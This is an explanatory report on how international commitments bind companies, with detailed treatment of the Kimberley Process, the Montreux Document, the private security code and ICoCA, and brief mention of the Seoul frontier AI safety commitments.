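# International commitments that bind companies: the Kimberley Process, the Montreux Document, the Christchurch Call and the Seoul AI commitments

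## How can an international commitment bind a company?

International commitments on business conduct are agreements, codes and declarations, written by governments or companies, that set out how companies should behave across borders. In a hybrid regime, governments and companies both take on commitments or share in running the arrangement, often alongside civil-society groups such as human rights organisations. The Kimberley Process, which dates from 2003, is a hybrid regime for the trade in rough diamonds. Other regimes cover private security companies, terrorist content online, and cybersecurity. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to safety commitments on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.

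Arms-control treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bind states, but private companies hold the most capable AI systems. An international agreement to limit AI would therefore need some way to bind those companies as well. The Kimberley Process, the Montreux Document and the Christchurch Call offer evidence about which ways work.

### Why treaties stop at the state

A treaty binds the states that join it. A company exists under national law, and a treaty ordinarily affects it only when a state turns the treaty's rules into duties under its own law.

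The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained this mechanism in an advisory opinion on deep-seabed mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows private companies to mine the international seabed, but it binds only the states that are party to it, so it reaches companies through the states that sponsor them. A company may apply for a mining contract only if a member state sponsors it, and the company must be a national of that state or be effectively controlled by the state or its nationals. States may refuse to sponsor a company, but a state that agrees takes on a duty under international law to ensure, within its own legal system, that the company follows the rules.

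The sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company comply, which lawyers call an obligation of due diligence, but it does not guarantee that the company will. When a company breaks the rules, its sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duty. A state that has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures is not liable for the damage. A company can therefore break the seabed rules even though every state involved has kept the treaty. Seabed miners also hold contracts with the International Seabed Authority, the body that controls mining under the Convention, so the Authority has direct power over them, which is unusual in international law.

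*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) describes how international organisations typically regulate private actors indirectly, by requiring or urging member states to do it, and seldom address those actors themselves. The European Union is an exception because it can adopt rules that take direct effect in national legal systems. Attempts to write global rules for companies directly have gone badly. A UN draft code of conduct for transnational corporations failed, and business opposed later UN draft norms on companies and human rights.

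Leaving the matter to each state also has problems. Abbott and Snidal pointed out that many developing countries have satisfactory labour laws but lack the means to monitor and enforce them. A company's home state, where it is registered or has its headquarters, is often richer and better equipped, but its officials struggle to collect information about operations abroad, and the people harmed by those operations have no vote there. Hybrid regimes and voluntary codes developed where state regulation fell short.

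### Soft law

Most of these arrangements are soft law. A soft-law text states the conduct expected of its signatories without binding them legally. A signatory is a company or government that has publicly endorsed such a text, whether or not anyone checks its conduct. Abbott and Snidal contrast soft law with hard law, which consists of mandatory rules backed by civil, administrative or criminal penalties. Soft law tends to use general wording and flexible targets, and to require signatories to set up a management system or disclose results. A signatory that ignores a soft-law text breaks a promise, but it does not break the law unless a separate legal obligation applies.

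Governments often prefer soft law because treaties are slow and may attract few members. For example, negotiations on a UN convention against mercenaries began in the late 1970s, but the convention entered into force only in 2001. *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)* (Buzatu and Siebens, 2024) reports that 37 states have ratified it and that enforcement is almost non-existent. In 2006 Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross instead opened talks on a text that would restate existing international law. Governments adopted this text, the Montreux Document, in September 2008. It covers the obligations of states that hire private military and security companies, host them or serve as their home state. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA, *The Montreux Document*), 61 states and three international organisations now support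 it. Comparing these numbers somewhat overstates the advantage of soft law, because a government gives up much less by endorsing a text without new obligations than by ratifying a treaty.

Abbott and Snidal noted that some firms adopted largely symbolic voluntary codes in the hope of averting mandatory regulation, and critics exposed some of those codes as shams. But a voluntary standard can become hard to refuse. Customers may demand it, campaigners may press for it, and an industry association may write it into its rules. Courts sometimes consider voluntary standards when they interpret broad legal duties, and legislatures sometimes make the standards compulsory.

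### Four routes to a company

An international commitment can bind a company through a national statute, a contract with a public buyer, membership of a body that requires certification, or the company's own public promise. These routes differ mainly in who can act when the company breaks the rules and what it stands to lose.

A national statute gives the commitment the force of law. Swiss law, for instance, requires providers of certain security services in "complex environments" abroad to report their activities and to join the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which oversees private security firms' compliance with a 2010 code. Regulators and courts can enforce a statute, and a company cannot escape it by resigning from an association. However, a statute binds only the firms within one state's reach, and its effect depends on whether that state is willing to apply it and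 has enough staff to do so.

A public buyer can bind a company by making a commitment a condition of paid work. Buzatu and Siebens report that Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and the UN have all adopted policies that require security contractors providing particular services to be ICoCA members in good standing. The buyer need not be the company's home state, so a contract can apply across borders where a statute would not. These requirements do not bind companies that do not seek such contracts.

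Under membership with certification, a company joins a body, accepts its rules and lets an outsider check it. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a company, or in other regimes a shipment of goods, meets a stated standard. For example, a security firm that joins ICoCA as a full member without certification must get certified by an approved third party by the end of the third year after joining. Abbott and Snidal drew on research that treats such schemes as clubs, in which members gain a better reputation and customers gain an easy way to tell good firms from bad ones. On this view, expulsion harms a company only to the extent that it benefited from that reputation.

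The last route is a public promise by the company itself. At Seoul, the sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in France. These frameworks are policies on how a company will assess severe risks from its frontier AI and what it will do at set thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, calls the commitments voluntary. Ten countries and the European Union adopted a separate text at the same summit, as the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows.

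A standard can bind companies in several of these ways in turn, as the private security code did. More than 700 companies signed it before any body existed to check whether they followed it. ICoCA, founded in 2013, added monitoring and a complaints process. Government buyers then wrote membership into their contracting policies, and Switzerland wrote it into law. Buzatu and Siebens call this "coregulation" and argue that the contracts and laws make the code enforceable, which it was not on its own. If a company has only signed, the consequences of a breach depend on whether anyone notices and cares.

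### The governance triangle

Such schemes also differ in who runs them. *The Governance Triangle* (2009), a book chapter by Abbott and Snidal, compares them on a triangular diagram with states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at the corners. The NGO corner includes trade unions and socially responsible investors as well as campaign groups. Each scheme is a point, and the larger a group's share in governing the scheme, the closer the point lies to that group's corner. Schemes run by one group sit in the corners, those shared by two lie along the edges, and those shared by all three lie in the centre.

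Which groups take part in a scheme matters because each contributes something different. Firms know their own operations, NGOs can bring independence and knowledge of how firms behave, and states can compel compliance. Abbott and Snidal argued that a standard written by firms and NGOs together may be easier to put into practice than an NGO code and more credible than an industry code. They were less hopeful about schemes without state involvement, which depend for their authority on the firms they regulate and on consumers, campaigners and investors. They judged pressure from these groups weaker and less certain than state action. They proposed that states convene, support and steer private schemes, which they called orchestration.

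Abbott and Snidal placed the Kimberley Process in the centre of the triangle. *The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) applied the model to online content and classed the Christchurch Call, then a few weeks old, as a joint scheme of states and firms. The other positions in the table below come from the same test. ICoCA is in the centre because companies, governments and civil-society groups have equal numbers of seats on its board. The Seoul commitments are between states and firms, but nearer the firms, because in a UK government press release South Korea's minister credited the companies with establishing them "in collaboration with" the two host governments. The two cybersecurity texts are harder to place, and their positions are based on who signs them.

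| Regime | Year | Subject | Who signs or joins | Legally binding? | Place on the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | 2003 | Rough diamonds | States, and the EU as a bloc | Not a treaty; national laws bind traders | Centre |
| Montreux Document | 2008 | Private military and security companies in armed conflict | States and international organisations | No; it restates existing law | Outside |
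| Private security code and ICoCA | 2010 and 2013 | Conduct of private security firms | Companies sign the code; governments and civil-society groups also join ICoCA | No, unless a law or contract requires membership | Centre |
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord | 2018 | Protection of technology users from cyberattacks | Technology companies | No | Firms' corner |
| Paris Call | 2018 | Security in cyberspace | States, companies and civil-society groups | No | Centre |
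| Christchurch Call | 2019 | Terrorist and violent extremist content online | Governments and technology companies | No | Between states and firms |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 2024 | Severe risks from frontier AI | AI companies | No | Between states and firms, nearer firms |

The Montreux Document falls outside the triangle because Abbott and Snidal included only schemes that regulate firms directly, and the Document addresses states. They also cautioned that every placement is approximate, since a group may write a scheme's rules and then have little part in applying them. The model leaves out enforcement, so two regimes can both sit at the triangle's centre even if one has expelled members and the other has never opened a case.

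### What counts as enforcement

Technical standards, such as those that let one firm's parts fit another's, largely enforce themselves, because each firm gains by using what the others use. Commitments on conduct, as Abbott and Snidal put it, have the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that restrains itself loses by it, much of the benefit goes to other people, and each firm does better by cheating whatever its rivals do. Firms therefore need some further incentive to keep such commitments.

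A regime's enforcement record consists of the documented breaches, findings and sanctions under it, and what changed afterwards. A sanction here is any cost imposed for a breach, such as suspension, loss of trade or contracts, or a fine. Five questions bring out the record:

1. Who can detect a breach?
2. Who judges whether a breach has occurred?
3. What sanction exists?
4. How often has anyone used it?
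5. What changed afterwards?

The first three correspond to monitoring, ruling on compliance and imposing sanctions, which Abbott and Snidal expect of any full regulatory system. The last two concern practice.

Inspectors can look for breaches, or workers, residents or rivals can report them. Both methods need a rule clear enough to show when a company has broken it. The Seoul text requires that outsiders or the company be able to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, found many commitments too vague to determine whether a company had kept them.

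A court, an independent auditor, a committee of fellow members or the company itself may judge whether the company has kept its commitment. Who judges matters most when the facts are disputed and the company holds the information. The AGORA copy of the Seoul commitments names no outside body to rule on breaches. Each company is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its adherence.

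The sanctions a regime has on paper may be a poor guide to the ones it uses. The constitution of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour rights, provides for both routine supervision of member states and formal complaints. When Abbott and Snidal wrote, only supervision was in regular use, and it relied on persuasion, publicity and peer pressure. The number of sanctions imposed can also mislead, since a regime that has imposed none may have compliant members or may have nobody checking compliance.

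The fifth question is the hardest to answer. A company may improve after a finding because of the finding, or because of a new law, a lost customer or a change of management. It can even be unclear whether the evidence shows improvement. Buzatu and Siebens read recent complaint figures at ICoCA as a sign that more people knew of the procedure and used it, but worse conduct by security firms could also have produced more complaints.

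## How does the Kimberley Process control the diamond trade, and whom has it punished?

The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds. Each participant, either a state or the EU as a bloc, certifies the rough diamonds that leave its territory and turns away those that arrive without a certificate. The rules apply to governments, so diamond companies are subject to them through the customs law of the country where they trade. The heaviest penalty for a breach is exclusion from the trade, which affects a whole country, including companies that have done nothing wrong.

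### How the scheme began

During the 1990s, rebel movements in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. The UN Security Council restricted imports of rough diamonds from both countries and from Liberia, but the sanctions did not stop the trade or the fighting. The Council of the European Union conceded this in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), the law that applies the Kimberley scheme in the EU.

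Two campaign groups described how the trade worked, Global Witness in a December 1998 report on Angola and Partnership Africa Canada in a January 2000 report on Sierra Leone. A UN panel of experts backed their findings in March 2000. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015), the diamond industry and the governments of diamond-dependent countries feared a consumer boycott. In May 2000 South Africa invited governments, companies and campaigners to a meeting in Kimberley. The talks lasted 30 months, and the scheme came into force on 1 January 2003.

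The Kimberley Process's founding text defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. The definition does not cover diamonds that pay for a government's army. Because it concerns only the financing of war, attacks by soldiers, police or guards on the people who dug up a diamond do not by themselves make it a conflict diamond.

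Governments, industry and civil society negotiated the scheme together, but only governments take its decisions. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to the Kimberley Process's *Find answers to the big challenges we face*. The World Diamond Council (WDC), which the industry founded in July 2000, and the Civil Society Coalition, an alliance of NGOs, attend as observers. They also sit on working groups and join inspection teams. One WDC president described the industry as having "no vote, but a clear voice", according to *WDC Newsletter 46*. The scheme's place at the centre of Abbott and Snidal's triangle therefore reflects who takes part more than who makes the decisions.

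### One parcel from the mine to the cutting centre

A dealer in Sierra Leone might export a parcel of local riverbed diamonds to a trader in Antwerp, who would sell it to a cutting firm in India.

The controls start in Sierra Leone, where the government must keep conflict diamonds out of its exports and be able to trace each shipment back to the mine. The scheme lets each participant choose most of its methods, but it recommends that governments license diggers and dealers, make dealers keep records of purchases and sales for five years, and route cash purchases through banks.

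Every later step in the chain depends on these early records. Scientists have not agreed on the best way to determine where a diamond came from, so officials rely on paperwork. If someone smuggles a stone into the country and sells it to a licensed dealer who records it as local, the stone can leave with a genuine certificate.

To export the parcel, the dealer takes it to a government office. Officials there verify its source, pack it in a tamper-resistant container and issue the certificate, as the Responsible Jewellery Council's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme and WDC SoW RJC Guidance* explains. The certificate must resist forgery and carry a unique number. It lists the exporter, the importer, the weight in carats, the value in US dollars, the number of parcels and the dates of issue and expiry. If all the stones come from one country, it also names that country.

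These certificates are on paper. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has issued its first digital certificate for a real shipment, but only alongside the compulsory paper one, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026). A code on the digital version lets officials in the receiving country confirm who issued it and when. That should make forgeries easier to catch, but it does not help officials detect smuggled stones that have genuine certificates.

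When the shipment reaches Antwerp, EU law bars its entry unless a participant has validated the certificate, the seals are intact and the certificate clearly identifies the consignment. Officials may open every container or only some, chosen by risk. If the contents match the certificate, they confirm the import within ten working days. If something is wrong, they detain the shipment and, within a month, notify the European Commission and the authority that supposedly issued the certificate. They may release the diamonds if the fault was unintentional and someone has corrected it. Under the scheme, the importing country should also confirm receipt to the exporting country, so that officials in Sierra Leone can check that the parcel they sent is the one that arrived.

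The Antwerp trader needs a new certificate before sending the stones on. EU officials issue one only if the trader can show that the diamonds entered the EU lawfully and are going to another participant. The certificate is valid for up to two months. Officials in India then repeat the import check, and the stones go to the cutting firm. More than 90% of the world's diamonds pass through Indian cutting and polishing workshops, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). Government certification ends at the cutting firm because the scheme covers only rough diamonds.

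The scheme forbids participants to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it, so that dealers can't avoid these checks by selling elsewhere. Participants account for 99.8% of world production, according to *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (News India Times, 2026), and include the main trading and cutting centres. India alone imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, worth around $11 billion, according to IANS. A country outside the scheme loses lawful access to India's market and nearly every other.

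The founding text is soft law. Under it, each participant "should" demand certificates and refuse to trade with non-participants. The EU regulation makes the same conduct compulsory and requires member states to set penalties that deprive offenders of any economic benefit.

### The System of Warranties

Under the System of Warranties, which the WDC proposed, companies that sell diamonds also state on every invoice that the stones come from legitimate sources and are conflict-free. The system covers both rough and polished stones, whereas the government certificates cover only rough ones.

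A seller can base this guarantee on personal knowledge or on a written guarantee from its own supplier. Because each company in the chain can rely on the one before it, honest traders may pass on a statement that was false from the start.

The EU regulation gives trade organisations a reason to enforce the guarantee. An organisation can apply for official recognition if its rules require members to give the guarantee and forbid them to buy from suspect sources or from countries outside the scheme. Members must keep their invoices for at least three years and have an independent auditor certify the records. If a proper inquiry finds that a member has seriously broken these undertakings, the organisation must expel it and publicise the expulsion. In return, EU officials may accept a member's signed declaration as proof that diamonds entered the EU lawfully. Expulsion punishes the company itself,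 whereas the Kimberley Process can act only against the company's country.

### How participants check one another

Each participant reports by the end of March on how it applied the scheme in the previous year. A working group on monitoring compares the reports with trade data and summarises its findings for the plenary, the annual meeting of participants and observers.

Inspections supplement the reports. *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, which Benson wrote for the WDC, describes review visits to each participant at least once every five years. A team of about five people from other governments, industry and civil society spends roughly a working week in the country. If there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, the chair can propose a special review mission at any time, but the suspected country must consent to the mission and to its size, membership and terms of reference.

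The inspectors' reports go to all participants and observers but almost never become public. Benson defended this secrecy, arguing that confidentiality allows frank discussion and that the aim is to solve problems, not simply to shame governments. He reported that in most of the difficult cases, programmes based on the inspectors' advice eased the problem. He was writing for an industry body with a stake in the scheme's reputation, and outsiders can do little to test his claim while the reports stay confidential.

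Trade statistics make it possible to check a suspected country without its consent to a visit. Participants publish import and export figures every quarter and production figures every six months. If one country records exports of 100,000 carats worth $10 million to another, the importing country's figures should show the same amounts. A gap may point to smuggling, false valuation or a clerical error, and has to be investigated to determine the cause.

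Export and import figures can match even when a dealer has passed off a smuggled stone as local, because both countries will record it. Experts therefore also use a method called footprinting, which compares a country's exports with the typical characteristics of the diamonds it produces. The KP Civil Society Coalition reported that WDC experts helped Ghana identify diamonds that came from elsewhere.

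### Sanctions and the consensus rule

The Kimberley Process's *Working Groups and Committees* explains that a committee advises the chair when a participant fails to meet the requirements, and that the case can end in removal from the scheme. The participants can also suspend a country's diamond trade while it remains a member. Both measures cut the country off from other participants. The Kimberley Process cannot fine governments or companies.

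Participants decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the founding text only directs the chair to hold consultations. It does not provide for a vote or exclude a country from decisions about its own conduct, so on a literal reading a participant could veto its own punishment.

According to the Civil Society Coalition's list, all but two of the 54 participants met the minimum requirements in November 2014. Those in good standing included Côte d'Ivoire, where diamonds had helped fund a conflict. The exceptions were the Central African Republic, which was suspended, and Venezuela, which had "withdrawn". A country that withdraws still faces the scheme's main sanction, because participants may not trade with outsiders.

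### The Central African Republic, 2013 to 2024

In 2013 the Seleka, an alliance of rebel groups partly financed by diamonds, overthrew the government of the Central African Republic. The Kimberley Process responded by temporarily banning the country's diamond trade. According to the Antwerp World Diamond Centre's notice *Kimberley Process Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic (Temporary Suspension)*, the participants judged that the country could not meet the minimum requirements and that conditions there ruled out further checks.

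The embargo lasted eleven years. Its later stages appear in IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, an analysis by the International Peace Information Service, a research group that belongs to the Civil Society Coalition. In 2016, after the country had restored constitutional order, the Process allowed exports from zones that met four conditions:

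- the government controlled the zone;
- rebels did not interfere there;
- people could move around safely;
- officials could monitor and trace the diamonds.

Eight districts in the southwest qualified to export between 2016 and 2019. Traders complained that the controls delayed shipments and made steady financing hard to get. In 2019 the Process stopped requiring approval before each export and accepted notification instead, with checks afterwards. Most of the country's diamond areas stayed closed to legal exports until the November 2024 plenary lifted the embargo altogether.

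IPIS concluded that the embargo had failed to stop conflict financing or curb smuggling. Traders paid miners less because the stones were stigmatized. Many miners turned to gold, which was not under sanctions, and gold became a growing source of money for armed groups. IPIS did not estimate how much the rebels would have earned from diamonds without the embargo, so the ban may have reduced their income without ending it. The harm to miners is easier to establish. The embargo applied equally to people who dealt with rebels and people who did not, and miners could not earn an exemption through good conduct.

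Politics played a large part in the decision to lift the embargo. Russia first put the idea on the agenda when it chaired the Process in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 Russian Wagner mercenaries joined the Central African army's offensive against the rebels, and their involvement in the country's diamond trade became controversial. In February 2024 the Emirati chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, visited the country to show that a long-postponed review mission was feasible. The mission took place in September, and two months later the participants reopened the trade with immediate effect, asking only that the government report on its progress at the 2025 meetings.

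Armed groups still dominated the northeast and exploited its diamonds and gold. In the week of the decision, the UN Security Council extended its peacekeeping mission in the country, citing the threat from those groups.

Civil society groups were uneasy about the lifting of the embargo, but not all of them opposed it. Jaff Bamenjo, the civil society coalition's coordinator, called it "the right decision" in the statement that the Kimberley Process (2024) issued after the plenary. IPIS wrote that delegates had paid little attention to UN and NGO reports of insecurity in mining areas. It predicted that this would be the last Kimberley embargo, because if participants could not recognise conflict diamonds where armed groups were still exploiting mines, they were unlikely to recognise them anywhere else.

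### Russia since 2022

The Kimberley Process imposed no comparable sanction on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Under the 2003 definition, diamonds that finance a state's army are not conflict diamonds, so Russian stones still qualify for certificates. In the statement *Kimberley Process* (2025), a spokesperson for the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) said Russia produces about a third of the world's diamonds and complained that participants had been unable to discuss within the Process how those diamonds fund the war.

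The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, acted outside the scheme to sanction Russian diamonds. The Responsible Jewellery Council warns traders that a deal can comply with the Kimberley rules and still be illegal if it involves someone under national or international sanctions. A valid certificate is therefore no longer enough to sell a Russian diamond in every participant's market.

IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025), an article on a diamond-trade news site, reported that African producers accused Western countries of using these sanctions to bypass the Kimberley Process. But IPIS credited the sanctions with prompting significant advances in tracing diamonds, which could also help buyers avoid suspect stones from the Central African Republic.

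### The failed redefinition in Dubai

Participants had tried before to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, including at plenaries in New Delhi in 2019 and Gaborone in 2022. A new three-year review produced another proposal, which came before the Dubai plenary of 17–21 November 2025. It would have covered violence by any armed group outside the state, from militias and mercenaries to criminal gangs and private security firms. It would also have extended the scheme from the financing of rebellion to armed conflict and systematic or widespread violence, and recognised mining communities as people the scheme should protect, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025), an article in the trade publication Mining.com.

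As worded, the proposal could have covered mercenaries such as Wagner's but would not have covered the government forces that fought beside them. Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the EU opposed it because it left out state forces, and their opposition was enough to defeat it.

The EU's stated position was that diamonds should never fund conflict, whoever is fighting. *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025), a report in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, noted that many people involved in the Process thought the EU was really aiming at Russia. Both accounts may be true. The gap in the definition is also older than the war in Ukraine, as soldiers and police in some countries had already used violence in diamond areas.

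The African Diamond Producers Association, which represents producing governments, argued that a clause on state forces would intrude on national sovereignty, go beyond the scheme's purpose and probably politicise the scheme. Its members had their own reasons to want reform. Ellah Muchemwa, the association's executive director, told JCK that there are fewer rebel movements than when the scheme began, so the old definition covers little. She also pointed to falling diamond revenues and the scheme's role in consumer confidence.

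The WDC sided with the African producers. Its president, Feriel Zerouki, said a few participants had blocked a reform with wide support, and objected that treaties do not use the term "state actors". She believed agreement had been extremely close. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, thought the proposal never had a chance, because the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

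Either side could look like the minority, depending on how one counted countries. Bin Sulayem said that 30 countries had endorsed the text and a very small minority had stopped it. IDEX Online counted 32 countries against, because the EU's single seat represents 27 states. One objection would have been enough to block the text, so neither count affected the result.

A text that included state forces would also have failed, because African governments, Russia and Russia's allies opposed it. This supports Bamenjo's closing remark that "vetoes came from all sides", reported in Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025). The Civil Society Coalition wanted state forces included but had no vote.

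The plenary also ended without a joint communiqué or a chair for 2026. Israel had blocked Qatar's bid for the chair earlier in the year, and South Africa objected when the UAE offered to stay on. The United States did not attend, even online.

India eventually took the chair and scheduled the next plenary in New Delhi for 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to IANS's *India bolsters ties with diamond-producing countries* (2026). At the opening session, Ronnie VanderLinden, the WDC's new president, urged participants to settle the definition that week instead of waiting for another review cycle. "We need a decision on two words," he said, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* (1 December). The 2003 definition was still in force when the meeting opened.

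### What consensus costs and what it protects

Because the Kimberley Process decides by consensus, a sanction depends on the accused state's allies as well as on the evidence. The Central African Republic was a comparatively easy case in 2013. Rebels had toppled its government, so the facts fitted the definition of conflict diamonds, and no participant had to condemn another's army. Russia is a far larger producer and has allies among the participants. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the scheme can act more readily against a weak state than a powerful one. A single objector can also keep an embargo in place after most participants want it lifted.

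Defenders of the rule point to the scheme's lack of legal authority. Benson contrasted it with the UN and the World Trade Organization, which can dictate some terms to their members. The Kimberley Process relies on each government to pass and enforce its own diamond laws, and a government is more likely to do that if it agreed to the decision. The World Diamond Council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process* conceded that the system can be cumbersome, but credited it with removing, within several years of its launch, almost all diamonds that financed civil war.

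Conflict diamonds made up as much as 15% of world production in the 1990s, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition, and the Kimberley Process now puts their share below 0.1%. But the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone may explain part of that fall, and the Kimberley Process figure excludes every diamond outside its narrow definition of conflict diamonds.

The better argument for consensus is that it keeps nearly all of the trade inside the scheme. The ban on trade with outsiders is a severe penalty only while outsiders have few others to trade with. If participants could expel a member by majority vote and had expelled Russia in 2022, India and other importers would have had to give up about a third of the world's rough diamonds or leave the scheme. If enough of them had left, a second market would have grown up without Kimberley certificates, and rebels elsewhere could have sold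 their stones there. Because Russia is still a member, its exports remain subject to seals, certificates and statistical reporting. But the other participants have to accept its diamonds as conflict-free, even though the EU says they pay for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Shortly before the Dubai plenary, however, IMPACT, an organisation that works on natural resources in areas with human rights problems, called the Kimberley Process a poor model for other minerals. It noted that other sectors had moved towards due diligence, which makes companies responsible for investigating their own supply chains. A government can impose that duty on companies under its jurisdiction without waiting for every other government to agree.

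## How are private security companies held to the Montreux Document and their code of conduct?

The Montreux Document addresses states, while the 2010 code of conduct addresses private security companies. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which oversees the code, can expel members that break it. But ICoCA publishes little about individual cases, and it does not attribute any expulsion in its recent figures to abuse.

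### What the Montreux Document asks of states

Demand for private military and security companies grew after the Cold War, and some came to employ well over 10,000 people. Many people believed these contractors worked in a legal vacuum. Seventeen governments, including those of the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, drafted the Montreux Document to correct that belief. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) published it with the International Committee of the Red Cross. The document takes no position on whether states should hire such companies.

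The Document covers private businesses that provide military or security services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves". Those services include guarding people and convoys, operating weapons systems, detaining prisoners and training local forces.

Part One of the Montreux Document lists obligations that states already have under treaties and customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. A state that neglects one of these obligations may be breaking international law even if it never endorsed the Document. Part Two recommends good practices, which are not binding.

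Most of the duties depend on a state's relationship to the company. If the United States hired a British firm to guard convoys in Iraq, the United States would be the contracting state, Iraq the territorial state and the United Kingdom the home state. During an armed conflict, all three must do what is in their power to make the firm respect international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. They must not encourage violations and must take steps to prevent and suppress them. They must also have criminal laws against grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial.

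The contracting state must also make sure that the guards know the law and are trained in it. It may not hire a company for work that humanitarian law reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. The state is responsible for the company's crimes, and owes reparations, if the guards belong to its armed forces or serve under its command, exercise governmental authority on its behalf, or act on its instructions or under its effective control. Signing a contract does not by itself make the state responsible.

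Because of this overlap, victims can turn to several governments, but each government has a reason to wait for the others. The territorial state is closest to the harm, yet during a war it may be the least able to act, and it is legally required to do only what is within its power.

Part Two describes how a state might meet its duties. A contracting state should decide which services it is willing to outsource, choose companies by set criteria, write conditions into their contracts and monitor the work. Territorial and home states should require companies to get authorisation. In *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, an FDFA interview marking the Document's fifteenth year, the Swiss official Franz Perrez said that 46 supporting states had a specific law on private security companies. He did not say how many of them passed the law because of the Document.

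Supporting states compare their experience in the Montreux Document Forum, which began in 2014 and has a network for national regulators. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) describes the Forum as a platform for informal exchange. Other governments there may question a government that fails to supervise its companies, but the Forum has no judicial power.

### What the code asks of companies

Companies cannot join the Montreux Document, but Switzerland helped launch a code of conduct for them in November 2010. The code turns human rights and humanitarian law into rules for running a security firm. It covers guards' behaviour and the management of weapons and ammunition. According to ICoCA's *2021-2022 Annual Report*, a company must also vet its subcontractors, keep reviewing their performance and require them to follow the code.

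Other provisions of the code cover grievance procedures and remedies for victims. A company must also avoid contracts that would "directly and materially conflict" with the code or with applicable law. ICoCA (2025) applied this test to a member company guarding a mine in Tanzania. The Montreux Document is about armed conflict, although its drafters thought it might be instructive in comparable situations. The code also applies where there is no war, such as to guards at a mine, an embassy or an aid agency's warehouse.

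### Who runs ICoCA

ICoCA is a non-profit association under Swiss law, based in Geneva. Governments, companies and civil-society organisations each hold four of the twelve seats on its board, so NGOs have a vote in ICoCA, which they lack in the Kimberley Process.

In April 2026, ICoCA included 189 companies and ten governments (ICoCA 2026). Belize and Panama were the latest governments to join. Far fewer governments have joined ICoCA than support the Montreux Document, and ICoCA's staff told its board that years of effort to recruit more had produced limited results. ICoCA's civil-society group included 60 organisations from 25 countries in late 2025.

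The ICoCA board can adopt resolutions only if at least eight directors attend, including two from each of its three groups, according to minutes from ICoCA (2025). Too few company directors attended the April 2026 meeting. One had sent two alternates, who did not count, so the board could discuss its business but not formally decide anything. The rule prevents any two groups from deciding without the third. A few absences in one group can therefore hold up a decision, although the board can settle some matters by email.

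A committee of directors handles certification, monitoring and complaints, and makes recommendations to the full board. In 2025 it had two directors from each group. So company directors help judge other companies, some of which may be their competitors or business partners, but they hold a minority of the seats.

ICoCA also admits observers, who cannot vote. Its website lists large clients of security firms among them, such as the mining company Rio Tinto and the security division of the oil company TotalEnergies. Observers must show support for the code, but ICoCA does not formally test their past conduct. When a client's application worried some directors in early 2026, the board discussed stricter criteria and left the matter for a later meeting.

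### Admission and certification

Companies can join ICoCA at three levels. Certified members have passed an outside audit, and transitional members have promised to pass one within the time limit. Affiliates need no outside certificate, but ICoCA monitors them and accepts complaints against them. At the end of October 2025 there were 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates.

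ICoCA investigates each applicant before admitting it. To become certified, a company must then show that an approved certification body has audited it against one of three recognised standards: the American PSC.1, its international counterpart ISO 18788, or ISO 28007 for maritime security. These standards concern management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has procedures for vetting guards and recording the use of force, but cannot guarantee how guards will behave.

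For years, too few certification bodies had the right accreditation, which is official recognition that a body is competent to audit against a particular standard. By 2022 ICoCA had responded by relaxing the requirement in countries where accreditation for the security standards was unavailable. It now accepts bodies there with a more general accreditation if they meet its own competency requirements. The number of approved bodies rose from eight in 2023 to 15 in June 2025. The relaxed rule makes certification available to firms in more countries, but ICoCA has to do more itself to make sure that auditors understand private security.

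Companies must renew their certification. In April 2026 the staff reported that 17 companies in ten countries had done so, and said that significant problems were rare at renewal because ICoCA monitors companies continuously. That may well be right, but renewals would also go smoothly if auditors mostly examined paperwork and missed what happened at the sites.

Some affiliates never move to a higher membership level, because they cannot afford the outside audit or their clients do not ask for it. A client who wants an audited company therefore has to check the company's level.

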